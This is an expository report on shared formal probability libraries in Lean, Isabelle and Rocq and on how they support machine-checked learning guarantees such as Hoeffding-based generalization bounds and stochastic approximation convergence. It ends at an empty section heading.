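# Shared formal libraries of probability theory for verifying learning systems

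## What a formal probability library is and what a learning guarantee needs from it

A formal library of probability theory is a maintained collection of definitions and theorems about random quantities, written as code so that a computer can check every proof step. Researchers who want a checked proof about a machine learning method build on such a library. The main ones are Mathlib for the Lean system, the Archive of Formal Proofs for Isabelle, and MathComp-Analysis for Rocq.

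Many of the learning results proved this way are generalization bounds. A learning algorithm picks a model because the model did well on a training sample. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, the gap between the model's error on that sample and its error on new data from the same distribution. The proof of the simplest such bound takes half a page in a textbook, but it relies on a large body of measure theory that the textbook leaves out and that somebody has to supply in a formal proof.

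### Proof assistants, checking kernels and libraries

A proof assistant is software that lets users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and checks each proof down to the basic rules of logic. Writing mathematics this way is called formalization. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

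Users rarely write out the elementary steps of a proof by hand. They call commands that search for the steps, or they ask an AI model for a proof. Nobody has to trust these tools, because the proof assistant's kernel, a small core program that accepts or rejects proofs, checks whatever they produce. A faulty search command wastes time but cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. However, a person still has to read the theorem's statement and decide whether its meaning matches its title.

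A checked proof also rests on axioms, and Lean can print the ones a given theorem uses. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026), a learning-theory paper with a Lean formalization, lists only the three standard ones. These are propositional extensionality (statements that imply each other count as equal), the axiom of choice, and the soundness of quotients (when a user sorts objects into classes, related objects land in the same class). Any other axiom on such a list is something the project assumed without proof.

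The library makes the system usable. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code by more than 700 contributors. A user who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it by name instead of proving it.

### The vocabulary of probability

Probability theory begins with a set Ω of possible outcomes. For a die, Ω has six members, and every subset can have a probability. For a real-valued measurement, trying to give every subset a probability causes technical problems, so the theory uses a sigma-algebra, which is a collection of subsets that contains Ω and is closed under complements and countable unions. Its members are called measurable sets, or events. A probability measure assigns each event a number between 0 and 1 and assigns 1 to Ω. The probability of a countable union of non-overlapping events is the sum of their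 probabilities.

A random variable is a measurable function on Ω, meaning that for every measurable set of values, the outcomes it maps into that set form an event. Its expectation is its integral against the probability measure. For a variable with finitely many values, this is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities. Random variables X₁, …, Xₙ are independent when, for all measurable sets A₁, …, Aₙ, the probability that every Xᵢ falls in Aᵢ equals the product of the separate probabilities. The product measure μⁿ, defined on lists of n outcomes, formalizes drawing n times independently from μ. It assigns probability μ(A₁)·μ(A₂)···μ(Aₙ) to the set of lists whose first entry is in A₁, second entry is in A₂, and so on.

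Mathlib follows these definitions closely. *Basic probability in Mathlib*, a Lean community guide for new users, explains that events in the library are just measurable sets and that a random variable is a function accompanied by a proof that it is measurable.

### A bound for a thousand classifiers

Suppose that an email provider has a finite class H of candidate spam filters and a sample of n correctly labeled emails. Each filter is a classifier, a function from emails to the labels "spam" and "not spam". The true error L(h) of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a new email, and its training error L̂(h) is the share of the n emails that h mislabels. The provider can compute L̂(h) and wants to know L(h).

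For one classifier that the provider fixed before seeing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. It is a concentration inequality, a bound on the probability that a random quantity falls far from its expected value. Let Zᵢ be 1 if h mislabels the i-th email and 0 otherwise. The Zᵢ are independent, they have expectation L(h), and their average is L̂(h). For every ε > 0,

P( |L̂(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

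Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the proof in full. It starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative random variable with expectation m reaches a level t > 0 with probability at most m/t. Take a number λ > 0 and apply this to the exponential of λ times the total deviation:

P( L̂(h) − L(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[ exp(λ(Z₁ − L(h))) ··· exp(λ(Zₙ − L(h))) ].

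Independence turns the expectation of the product into a product of n expectations. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds each factor: if a random variable X has expectation zero and lies in an interval [a, b], the expectation of exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8). Here the interval has length 1, so the right-hand side is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument with the signs reversed covers deviations in the other direction, which gives the factor 2. Seldin stresses the independence step because the proof fails without it and because the average of some dependent variables never approaches its expectation.

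The provider, however, tries every filter and keeps the one with the lowest training error. Because that filter was not fixed in advance, the inequality no longer holds for it as stated. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives the same warning about its own use of Hoeffding's bound. In an extreme example from Seldin, a university has 2n students, and a learner wants to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If H contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers, some member of H fits any sample of n students perfectly. Its predictions for the students outside the sample are no better than chance, so its expected true error is at least 1/4.

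The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any member of H has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

Since this bound holds for every member of H at once, it holds for the filter the provider chose, however the provider chose it. With |H| = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, 2|H|/δ is 40,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 gives 0.00053, whose square root is about 0.023. With probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample, a filter that mislabels 4% of the sample therefore has a true error of at most 6.3%.

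For a single fixed filter the same formula gives 0.014, and for a million filters it gives 0.030. The result depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the penalty for searching the class. The same book calls the bound too crude for real-valued neural networks, and a rough calculation supports this. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 settings, so H is finite, but ln|H| is about 22 million. Reducing the gap to 0.05 under this formula would require more than four billion examples. This report later covers bounds for infinite classes, which measure the richness of a class in other ways, together with the Lean projects that proved them.

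### What the formal proof needs in addition

The argument is complete by textbook standards, but a proof assistant would reject it in this form. Much of the code in a formal version handles details omitted above.

Formalizing a learning guarantee starts with the sample. "Draw n emails" has to become a probability measure on lists of n labelled emails, the product measure μⁿ, and each Zᵢ has to become a function of the i-th entry. A library's version of Hoeffding's inequality applies to a family of random variables on one common space, with a proof that they are independent. So somebody has to prove that the entries of a list drawn from μⁿ are independent in exactly the library's sense. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) needed this fact for *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, could not find it in Mathlib and wrote their own proof.

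A learning guarantee also has to deal with measurability. L(h) is the probability of a set, the labelled emails that h gets wrong, and many of the library's lemmas apply only to measurable sets. On a finite or countable data space this takes almost no work, since every set is measurable and Mathlib has a lemma for it. With real-valued inputs, each classifier needs a proof of measurability, or the theorem needs an extra hypothesis. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) devotes about a quarter of its formalization to measurability, even though a decision stump only compares a number with a threshold. Part of that work was needed because the theorem is about the output of one particular learning algorithm, so the algorithm itself has to be a measurable function of the sample. The finite-class bound doesn't need a measurable algorithm,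 because the event "some member of H has a large gap" is a union of finitely many events, whichever member the algorithm picks.

Proving integrability is more tedious than difficult. A function is integrable when it is measurable and its absolute value has a finite expectation. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to the integral of a function that is not integrable, so applying a familiar rule, such as splitting the expectation of a sum into a sum of expectations, could produce a false equation if integrability were not checked. The lemmas for these rules therefore require a proof of integrability. In the spam example, all quantities are bounded, so the proofs are short, but they are still required. Sonoda and colleagues report that each algebraic manipulation under the integral sign required a new integrability proof.

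The last ingredient is Hoeffding's lemma, which Mathlib now contains. Its proof on paper uses convexity, two derivatives and Taylor's theorem. Mathlib's documentation page *Sub-Gaussian random variables* states the lemma for a probability measure and a measurable random variable X that has expectation zero and lies in [a, b] with probability 1. Under these hypotheses, X is sub-Gaussian with parameter c = ((b − a)/2)², which means that exp(tX) is integrable for every real t and has expectation at most exp(ct²/2). A second theorem on the page shows that the sum of n independent variables with this property reaches a level s with probability at most exp(−s²/(2nc)). For the spam filters, c is 1/4 and s is nε, which gives exp(−2nε²), as before.

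With that theorem, the user still has to subtract the mean from each Zᵢ, pass from the sum to the average, apply the theorem again with the signs reversed, and take the union over H. The final step, from "fails with probability at most δ" to "holds with probability at least 1 − δ", also needs its own lemma, because Mathlib represents probabilities as non-negative numbers with infinity added, and subtraction among them stops at zero.

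The theorem that the checking kernel accepts is about a mathematical model of learning. In the model, the emails are independent draws from one distribution, future emails come from the same distribution, and the provider fixed H before looking at the sample. If spammers change their habits next month, the theorem will still be true but will no longer describe the provider's situation. The theorem is also not about a program. Tassarotti and colleagues point out that their "algorithm" operates on exact real numbers, so strictly speaking a computer couldn't run it. The SampCert project took on the separate problem of connecting theorems to running code.

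### Why projects share the foundations

Almost nothing in that list is specific to spam or to the class H. Later learning theorems reuse the product measure, the independence of its entries, the rules for integrals and Hoeffding's lemma unchanged. A project without a library has to build these first or find a way to do without them.

Some formal proofs of learning guarantees assume the probability results they need as axioms, and others prove them from scratch. Bagnall and Stewart proved a finite-class bound in Rocq in 2019. According to Tassarotti and colleagues, that proof used only discrete distributions and took Pinsker's and Gibbs' inequalities as axioms. Zinkevich later published a Lean library with its own theorems about finite classes. Although Mathlib was available, *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) proved a Bernstein-type concentration inequality from first principles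 and represented probability by weights on finite sets, which was all its lower bound required.

Compatibility is probably a better reason to share a library than saved labour. Two theorems combine only if they are about the same objects, and a lemma about weights on a finite set is of no direct use to someone whose data are real numbers. For this reason, the Lean community's guide advises authors to state even finite results for general measures. It is less clear than it was in 2019 how much labour a library saves, because AI has made rebuilding easy. Hales reports that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, came to 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

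In *Hoeffding's lemma*, a thread in Mathlib's public chat, Tsukamoto (2024) offered the lemma to the library as part of a plan to formalize a machine learning textbook. Rémy Degenne, who works on Mathlib's probability theory, asked him to state it using the library's existing definition of the moment generating function (the expectation of exp(tX), as a function of t). Degenne also warned that separate versions for ordinary and conditional probabilities would leave nearly identical proofs to maintain. He suggested a more general form that would cover both, but did not insist on it because it is obscure and might put off newcomers. Tsukamoto finished revising the lemma in March 2025.

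## Isabelle: an archive of separately authored entries

Users of Isabelle, a proof assistant dating from 1986, keep their formal mathematics in two main places. About fifteen people maintain the distribution, which comes with every download and holds general-purpose theories. The Archive of Formal Proofs holds separate entries that other users choose to submit, each with named authors. Manuel Eberl, an Archive editor, gave an example of the division in a 2025 talk, *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, saying that basic complex analysis belongs in the distribution and the Riemann zeta function in the Archive. The distribution's HOL-Probability library covers measure theory and basic probability, but much of the later work relevant to learning is in the Archive.

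### From coin flips to general measures

HOL stands for higher-order logic, the logic of Isabelle's main branch and of several related proof assistants. Probability theory in these systems began with Joe Hurd's thesis. Hurd wanted to verify programs that make random choices. In his model, a program receives an infinite sequence of coin flips. Each time it needs a random bit, it takes the first flip and passes the rest on. He therefore needed a probability measure on infinite sequences of bits. He obtained it from Carathéodory's extension theorem, which turns a consistent assignment of sizes to simple sets into a measure on the sigma-algebra those sets generate.

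Richter then used parts of the theory in Isabelle and added the Lebesgue integral. Coble ported the integral to HOL4 and generalized it. Lawrence Paulson began porting the result back to Isabelle, and Johannes Hölzl and Armin Heller continued the work. *Construction and Stochastic Applications of Measure Spaces in Higher-Order Logic* (Hölzl 2013) recounts this history and describes the resulting library, which by then had been mostly rewritten. Hölzl's library has a general type of measures that allows infinite values, and its random variables can take values in any space with a sigma-algebra, whereas Hurd's space supplied only discrete random variables.

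Hölzl also wanted users to construct their probability spaces instead of assuming that suitable ones exist. The more conditions an author places on an assumed space, the more likely those conditions are to contradict each other, which would make every statement provable. Three constructions make up the core of the thesis.

The Lebesgue measure assigns each interval its length and is used to define continuous distributions such as the normal distribution. Textbooks usually build it with Carathéodory's theorem. Hölzl instead used Isabelle's existing gauge integral, which generalizes the Riemann integral. A set of real numbers counts as measurable if the function that is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere has a gauge integral over [−n, n] for every n. Its measure is the supremum of those integrals. Using the gauge integral shortened the proof that the measure exists and made the fundamental theorem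 of calculus follow with little extra work.

Users need infinite product measures to construct infinitely many independent random variables. Hölzl first used finite product measures to assign probabilities to sets that restrict only finitely many coordinates, and showed that a set's probability does not depend on which finite set of coordinates describes it. To extend this assignment to a measure, he had to show that if a decreasing sequence of such sets has probabilities that stay above some positive number, then some point lies in all of them. His proof builds that point coordinate by coordinate. Another theorem in the thesis states that random variables are independent exactly when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. It immediately implies that the entries of a sample are independent, which Sonoda and colleagues had to prove for themselves in Lean twelve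 years later.

The third construction is the Markov chain, a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. For each state s, a transition matrix gives the distribution of the next state. The map from s to that distribution is a Markov kernel, a measurable map that assigns a probability measure on one space to each point of another. Hölzl built the measure on infinite paths from the infinite product, which avoided another long extension proof. For every time n and every state s, the construction draws in advance the state that would follow if the chain were in s at time n. A path follows these draws from the starting state. The probability that a path begins with given states is then the product of the transition probabilities, as required. Hölzl applied the result to two network protocols, one that assigns addresses and one that hides who sent a message.

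The thesis also covers information theory, for both discrete and continuous variables. It proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. For discrete distributions this is Gibbs' inequality, which Bagnall and Stewart took as an axiom.

### The central limit theorem

Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin (2014), in *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem*, put this library to its first severe test. Let X₀, X₁, … be independent random variables with the same distribution, mean c and variance σ² > 0, and let Sₙ be the sum of the first n. The theorem states that the distribution of

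(Sₙ − nc) / √(nσ²)

converges weakly to the standard normal distribution. Weak convergence means that the probability of a value at or below x converges to its limit at every x where the limiting probability is continuous in x. The restriction is necessary. A distribution concentrated on the point 1/n ought to converge to one concentrated on 0, yet the probability of a value at or below 0 is zero for every n and one in the limit.

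The proof follows Billingsley's textbook *Probability and Measure* and works with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random variable X is φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], where i is the imaginary unit. Independence turns the characteristic function of a sum into a product, just as it split the exponential in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Let ψ be the characteristic function of Xⱼ − c. The normalized sum then has the characteristic function

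φₙ(t) = ψ(t/√(nσ²))ⁿ ≈ (1 − t²/(2n))ⁿ → exp(−t²/2).

The approximation comes from a Taylor expansion of the exponential, in which the first-order term vanishes because the mean is zero. The limit is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution. Many textbooks derive this characteristic function using complex analysis that Isabelle did not have at the time, so the team computed all the moments of the normal distribution instead.

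The remaining step, from characteristic functions back to distributions, uses two theorems of Lévy. By the uniqueness theorem, two distributions with the same characteristic function are equal. This follows from an inversion formula that expresses the probability of an interval as an integral involving φ. By the continuity theorem, if the characteristic functions of a sequence of distributions converge at every t to that of a distribution μ, the distributions converge weakly to μ. To prove this, it is enough to show that every subsequence has a further subsequence converging weakly to μ. Helly's selection theorem, together with a check that no probability escapes to infinity, gives a further subsequence that converges weakly to some distribution ν. The characteristic function of ν is then the same limit, that of μ, so ν equals μ by uniqueness.

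The final step of the formal proof takes about 120 lines, but the repository behind it had about 13,000 when the team first finished. Helly's theorem takes 10 lines in Billingsley and 127 in Isabelle, and the inversion theorem takes 15 and about 170. The inversion theorem depends on the fact that the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to t approaches π/2 as t goes to infinity. Proving this is an ordinary calculus exercise, but the formal proof required Fubini's theorem, substitution, integration by parts and many proofs of continuity and integrability. Avigad and colleagues called the effort "somewhat demoralizing". A couple of times they used a library theorem that gave the value of an integral, then found that nobody had proved the function was integrable.

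They repaired such gaps in the library itself, so later users benefited. Hölzl replaced the real-valued integral with the Bochner integral, which also handles functions with complex or vector values, and the textbook construction of the Lebesgue measure replaced the one from his thesis. Isabelle's automatic prover for measurability matters even more for learning guarantees. A user marks the functions already known to be measurable, and the prover breaks a larger expression into its parts and assembles the proof. It also handles logical formulas, including "for all" and "there exists" over countable sets.

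The Isabelle distribution now includes the proof of the central limit theorem. According to Eberl, new material has since tended to go into the Archive instead.

### How the Archive works

Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive in 2004 so that users could publish and find proofs, and Isabelle's developers could see at once what a change to the system would break. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) put the Archive's size at 4.8 million lines in August 2025 and estimated that about half of its articles analyse or verify particular algorithms. In a talk the same year, Eberl reported 5.3 million lines in 929 entries by 566 authors and expected the thousandth entry in 2026. Half of the entries have fewer than about 3,200 lines.

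An author uploads the theory files with an abstract, and a server builds them in isolation before an editor sees them. The rules on the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Entry Submission* page ban the command "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof; leftover calls to Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs with outside provers; and proof steps that refer to names Isabelle generated automatically, since those names can change. A linter, a program that scans code for bad patterns, finds most violations. Editors enforce the linter's checks only for new submissions, as Baanen and colleagues note, so older entries can still contain banned patterns.

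The editors do nearly all the refereeing themselves. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *About* page lists eight editors, and a development version of the page listed ten in August 2026. The page describes the Archive as organized like a scientific journal, but Eberl says the editors see it as a data repository. An entry should formalize what its author says it does, be nontrivial and follow the style rules. It need not be novel, and nobody promises that its approach is the best. Eberl adds that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee even that an entry formalizes what its author says it does. Someone who builds on an entry therefore has to read its definitions.

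The editors guarantee that accepted entries keep working. Under the written rule, authors must agree to maintain their entry or name someone who will, and Isabelle's developers only assist. But in practice whoever breaks an entry repairs it, usually within a week or two. A developer who breaks forty entries by changing a lemma in the distribution fixes all forty. Eberl thinks it is unrealistic to expect authors to follow Isabelle's development forever. Servers rebuild nearly the whole Archive after each change, which takes about 45 minutes on eight machines. The repairs are extensive. Tobias Nipkow (2017), in *AFP statistics*, estimated that people modify every second line of an entry over time.

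Proofs outside the Archive do not receive this maintenance. Eberl gives the example of Avigad's formal proof of the prime number theorem, which stopped working as Isabelle changed. Upholding the guarantee for Archive proofs means that even a small improvement to the distribution can require days of repairs, and Eberl concedes that this may discourage innovation.

Authors can extend their own entries at any time. Under the archive's rules, they should add material rather than alter it, so that other people's entries don't break, and submit a new entry for radical changes. Nobody checks or enforces this. Readers see a frozen version that matches the current Isabelle release, while the maintained copy keeps changing until the next release.

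### Entries on probability and learning

The central limit theorem describes a limit and gives no error probability for a fixed sample size. Learning guarantees need concentration inequalities, and Isabelle has a good stock of them. Hoeffding's inequality is in HOL-Probability, and an Archive entry from 2023 adds Bennett's, Efron–Stein and McDiarmid's inequalities, among others. McDiarmid's is especially useful for learning. It applies to any function f of n independent variables whose value changes by at most cⱼ when only the j-th variable changes:

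P( f − E[f] ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + ··· + cₙ²)).

If f is the largest gap between true and training error over a whole class of spam filters, replacing one email changes f by at most 1/n. The bound is therefore exp(−2nε²), the same as for a single filter, regardless of the class's size. The user still has to bound E[f], using a measure of the class's richness.

dblp's *Archive of Formal Proofs, Volume 2025*, a bibliography, lists an entry by Emin Karayel on negatively associated random variables. Draws without replacement are an example. They are not independent, but a high value of one makes high values of the others less likely, and Hoeffding's bound still holds for their sum.

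Another entry from 2023 develops martingales, sequences in which the expected next value, given the values so far, equals the present value. They describe data that arrive one at a time and may depend on the past. Isabelle had conditional expectation only for real-valued functions, so the author first extended it to functions with values in Banach spaces, which include all finite-dimensional vector spaces.

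The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem is about random quantities Xₜ that evolve in continuous time. If there are positive constants a, b and C such that E[|Xₜ − Xₛ|ᵃ] ≤ C·|t − s|¹⁺ᵇ for all times s and t, then there is a process X′ that has continuous paths and agrees with X with probability 1 at each time. The paths are also Hölder continuous, meaning that over short times each path moves by at most a constant times a fixed power of the elapsed time. For Brownian motion, the expected fourth power of the movement between times s and t is 3|t − s|², so the condition holds with a = 4 and b = 1. Proving the theorem in Isabelle required developing stochastic processes, Hölder continuity and convergence in measure. The entry is presented as a step towards constructing Brownian motion, which a Lean project has since done.

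Michikazu Hirata's entries address a problem with random functions. A learner that outputs a function, or a Bayesian who puts a prior on functions, needs probability measures on a space of functions. But no sigma-algebra on the set of all measurable functions from the reals to the reals makes the operation "apply f to x" measurable in f and x together. Quasi-Borel spaces avoid this problem. A quasi-Borel space X is defined by which maps from the real line to X count as random elements, subject to a few closure conditions, rather than by which subsets of X are measurable. The functions between two quasi-Borel spaces again form a quasi-Borel space. The first entry, which Hirata wrote with Yasuhiko Minamide and Tetsuya Sato, includes a Bayesian regression whose prior is a distribution over functions.

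Hirata also formalized the disintegration theorem, which splits a joint distribution of inputs and labels into the input distribution and a Markov kernel that gives the label distribution for each input. The label space must be a standard Borel space, a condition that the real numbers and all countable sets meet. Learning theorists rely on this result whenever they write "the distribution of y given x".

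Several entries deal with machine learning. One from 2016 proves that some functions which a deep network computes with few nodes need exponentially many in a shallow one. Another, from 2022, proves the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which limits the number of ways a class of classifiers can label n points. The lemma is the combinatorial half of the classical generalization bounds for infinite classes. The front page of the Archive of Formal Proofs also lists verified algorithms for Markov decision processes (2021), the standard model in reinforcement learning, and an entry on the sigmoid function and the universal approximation theorem (2025). That theorem states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. It doesn't involve a sample, so it shows what a network could represent but not what training will find. None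 of the four entries contains a generalization bound.

### What separate entries cost

The Archive is an attractive place to publish because authors are named on their entries, keep the copyright, and can choose their own definitions without persuading anyone else to adopt them. In Mathlib, by contrast, every contribution has to fit a single library, and reviewers can ask for a different formulation, as Tsukamoto found with Hoeffding's lemma.

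The drawback is that authors have little reason to tidy up shared material. According to Eberl, most entries have no other entry building on them. Almost every project turns up basic lemmas that should be in a library but aren't, and authors tend to leave these in a separate file with a note that somebody should move them. The next person who needs such a lemma either imports an unrelated entry to get it or proves it again. Facts about multivariate polynomials, for instance, are scattered over half a dozen entries on other subjects that import one another. Eberl calls the situation "bad, but not bad enough for anyone to actually clean up the mess". Only a few people can add lemmas to the distribution, and Paulson, the main one who does so regularly, has retired.

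Probability probably has fewer conflicting definitions than algebra, because HOL-Probability gives authors one type of measure and one notion of independence to start from. Definitions can still differ in the entries built on top of it. In 2025 the Archive gained an entry by Sato and Minamide on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, and another by Hirata that uses quasi-Borel spaces. A user who wants to combine theorems from two such entries first has to prove how their definitions relate.

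The editors do not deny the overlap, but Eberl says the arrangement works well on the whole and that they have had no trouble with authors. The editors plan to encourage authors to point out systematically what should move elsewhere, and he hopes refactoring tools will make it easier to move. The number of submissions may be a harder problem. More than thirty of the entries listed for 2026 come from one team of three authors, on subjects from plane geometry to the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A handful of editors can keep up with that if they check only form and plausibility, but they would struggle to compare each new entry with everything already in the Archive.

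## Rocq: MathComp-Analysis and the libraries built beside it

Rocq is a proof assistant that was called Coq until 2025. Its users have no shared probability library comparable to Isabelle's HOL-Probability. Since 2009 they have built at least half a dozen libraries of probability or integration, most with their own definitions. The two that matter most for machine learning are MathComp-Analysis, which has a broad theory of measures and integrals, and FormalML, from IBM Research, which has a convergence theorem for learning algorithms.

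### A small library with strict conventions

MathComp-Analysis extends the Mathematical Components library (MathComp), which is mostly algebra. MathComp is known for formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the odd order theorem, by which every finite group with an odd number of elements can be built up from commutative groups. Baanen and colleagues put MathComp at 150,000 lines in 2025, about a thirtieth of the size of the Archive of Formal Proofs. Its team is also small, with sixteen contributors listed in the announcement of MathComp 1.18.0.

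MathComp arranges mathematical structures in a hierarchy. A field is a ring with extra properties, so every lemma about rings automatically applies to fields. A program called Hierarchy-Builder generates the code that links the structures. MathComp uses no classical axioms, such as the law that every statement is either true or false.

Analysis is awkward under that restriction, and MathComp-Analysis drops it. *An overview of MathComp-Analysis and its applications* (Affeldt et al., 2025) lists the three axioms the library adds. One is propositional extensionality, which is also standard in Lean. Another makes functions equal if they agree everywhere, and the third allows one to pick an object with a given property whenever such an object exists. The paper gives the library's size as about 100 files and 90,000 lines. Development continues, with a release dated 7 September 2026 (Rocq Prover,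 *package rocq-mathcomp-analysis*, 2026).

Measure theory needs the real numbers together with +∞ and −∞. Textbooks leave ∞ − ∞ undefined, but MathComp-Analysis sets it to −∞ to keep its rules uniform. Every sum then has a value, and MathComp's existing lemmas about long sums apply. This approach occasionally gives surprising results. For example, 1/(−∞) is also −∞, although 1/(+∞) is 0.

### From intervals to concentration inequalities

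Reynald Affeldt and Cyril Cohen built the Lebesgue measure in *Measure Construction by Extension in Dependent Type Theory with Application to Integration* (2022). They start from a semiring of sets, which is a collection that contains the empty set and the intersection of any two members, and in which the difference of any two members is a finite union of disjoint members. Half-open intervals form a semiring. For example, removing [1, 2) from [0, 3) leaves [0, 1) and [2, 3). Affeldt and Cohen apply Carathéodory's extension theorem to the lengths of these intervals to obtain the Lebesgue measure. They then define the Lebesgue integral and prove Fubini's theorem, which lets users compute a double integral one variable at a time.

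In 2022 the fundamental theorem of calculus for this integral was still only planned. By Affeldt's 2025 talk the library had it, along with integration by parts, substitution and differentiation under the integral sign. It also had the Radon–Nikodým theorem, which gives conditions under which one measure has a density with respect to another. Its ready-made distributions are the Bernoulli, binomial, Poisson, uniform, normal, exponential and beta.

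The library also contains Markov kernels and a more general variant whose measures need not have total mass 1. Affeldt uses this variant to give meaning to programs that draw random numbers and condition on observations. One such program models a game in which Alice wins each round with an unknown probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She has won five of eight rounds, and the first player to win six rounds wins the game. A series of transformations reduces the program to her probability of winning the game, 10/11.

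Concentration inequalities came later. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing concentration inequalities in ROCQ*, wanted them for election audits, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots. The team proved Markov's, Chebyshev's, Chernoff's and Cantelli's inequalities and then a sampling theorem. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and let 0 < θ < p. If

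n ≥ (3/θ²) · ln(2/δ),

the average of the Xᵢ lies within θ of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For θ = δ = 0.05 this requires 4,427 draws. Hoeffding's inequality, which is not on the team's list, gives the same guarantee with 738. In September 2025 the sampling theorem was still in a pull request, a proposed change to the library.

Much of the team's work went into side conditions, which also slowed the proof of the central limit theorem in Isabelle. An early version of their lemma on the covariance of X + Y and Z had eight integrability hypotheses. The new version has three, requiring X, Y and Z each to have a finite expected square. On a probability space this makes the variables and their products integrable, so the library can derive the rest. A second tool determines the signs of simple expressions. The library calls it 1,604 times, and it proves 729 goals.

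Even a numerical fact can require a long proof. The sampling proof uses the inequality x + x²/3 ≤ (1 + x)·ln(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1, which reduces to e² ≤ 8. The team's first proof of this bound took about 100 lines. CoqInterval, a separate tool for numerical bounds, proves it with one command.

### Why FormalML started from its own foundations

Rocq's older probability libraries were built for other purposes. Alea (2009) was for proofs about randomized algorithms and does not work with recent versions of Rocq. Infotheo began with Shannon's theorems on communication, which need only finite distributions. Polaris verifies concurrent programs that make random choices, using discrete probability theory. Machine learning mixes discrete and continuous data, as Tassarotti and colleagues point out, so a library for it needs general measures.

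Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun explain in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) that MathComp-Analysis had no measure theory they could use when work on FormalML began, so they built on Coquelicot, an established library of real analysis. Sylvie Boldo and colleagues were meanwhile developing another Lebesgue integral on Coquelicot, described in *A Coq Formalization of Lebesgue Integration of Nonnegative Functions* (2021), but it also came too late for FormalML.

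### Dvoretzky's theorem

Stochastic approximation finds an unknown number from noisy measurements. Suppose a measurement Y at the point x has expectation M(x), and we want the x at which M(x) = 0. Robbins and Monro's 1951 method repeats the step xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙYₙ. The step sizes aₙ must have an infinite sum, so that the iterates can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise dies out. The choice aₙ = 1/(n + 1) meets both conditions. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, Yₙ is the gradient of the loss on a randomly drawn example.

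Aryeh Dvoretzky's theorem of 1956 lets each step depend on the whole history:

Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Wₙ.

Here Tₙ is the step without noise and Wₙ is the noise. Given the history, Wₙ has expectation zero, and the sum of all E[Wₙ²] is finite. The theorem also assumes a target x* and non-negative numbers αₙ, βₙ and γₙ. The αₙ tend to 0, the βₙ have a finite sum and the γₙ an infinite one. For every possible history,

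|Tₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) − x*| ≤ max( αₙ, (1 + βₙ)·|xₙ − x*| − γₙ ).

Then Xₙ converges to x* with probability 1. Under the inequality, a step without noise either lands within αₙ of the target or gets closer by γₙ, apart from a small stretch βₙ.

The theorem applies, for example, to estimating a mean. Let Y have mean m and variance σ², and let the loss be (x − Y)²/2, whose derivative is x − Y. Stochastic gradient descent computes xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙ(xₙ − Yₙ). The noise term aₙ(Yₙ − m) has expected square aₙ²σ², so the noise condition holds. The rest of the step multiplies the distance to m by 1 − aₙ.

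Dvoretzky's inequality uses a subtraction instead of a multiplication. To get from one form to the other, the proof uses a result of Abel's, which gives numbers ρₙ that tend to 0 so slowly that the sum of aₙρₙ is still infinite. If xₙ is within ρₙ of m, the step ends within ρₙ of m, so ρₙ serves as αₙ. Otherwise the step gets closer to m by at least aₙρₙ, so aₙρₙ serves as γₙ. With aₙ = 1/(n + 1), xₙ is the running average of the measurements, and the conclusion is the strong law of large numbers for variables with finite variance. Vajjha and colleagues proved the multiplicative form as a corollary.

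Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, fits the same pattern. It estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state from observed transitions. With exact expectations, each full update would shrink the largest error in these estimates by a fixed factor. Using observed transitions instead adds noise with mean zero.

The formal theorem covers only a single real number, whereas Q-learning maintains a table whose entries depend on one another. The team's proof that Q-learning converges was still future work in 2022. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Its main inequality also rules out a second point where the gradient vanishes, because a noiseless step from such a point would not move any closer to x*. Neural network losses typically have many such points.

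### What the proof needed first

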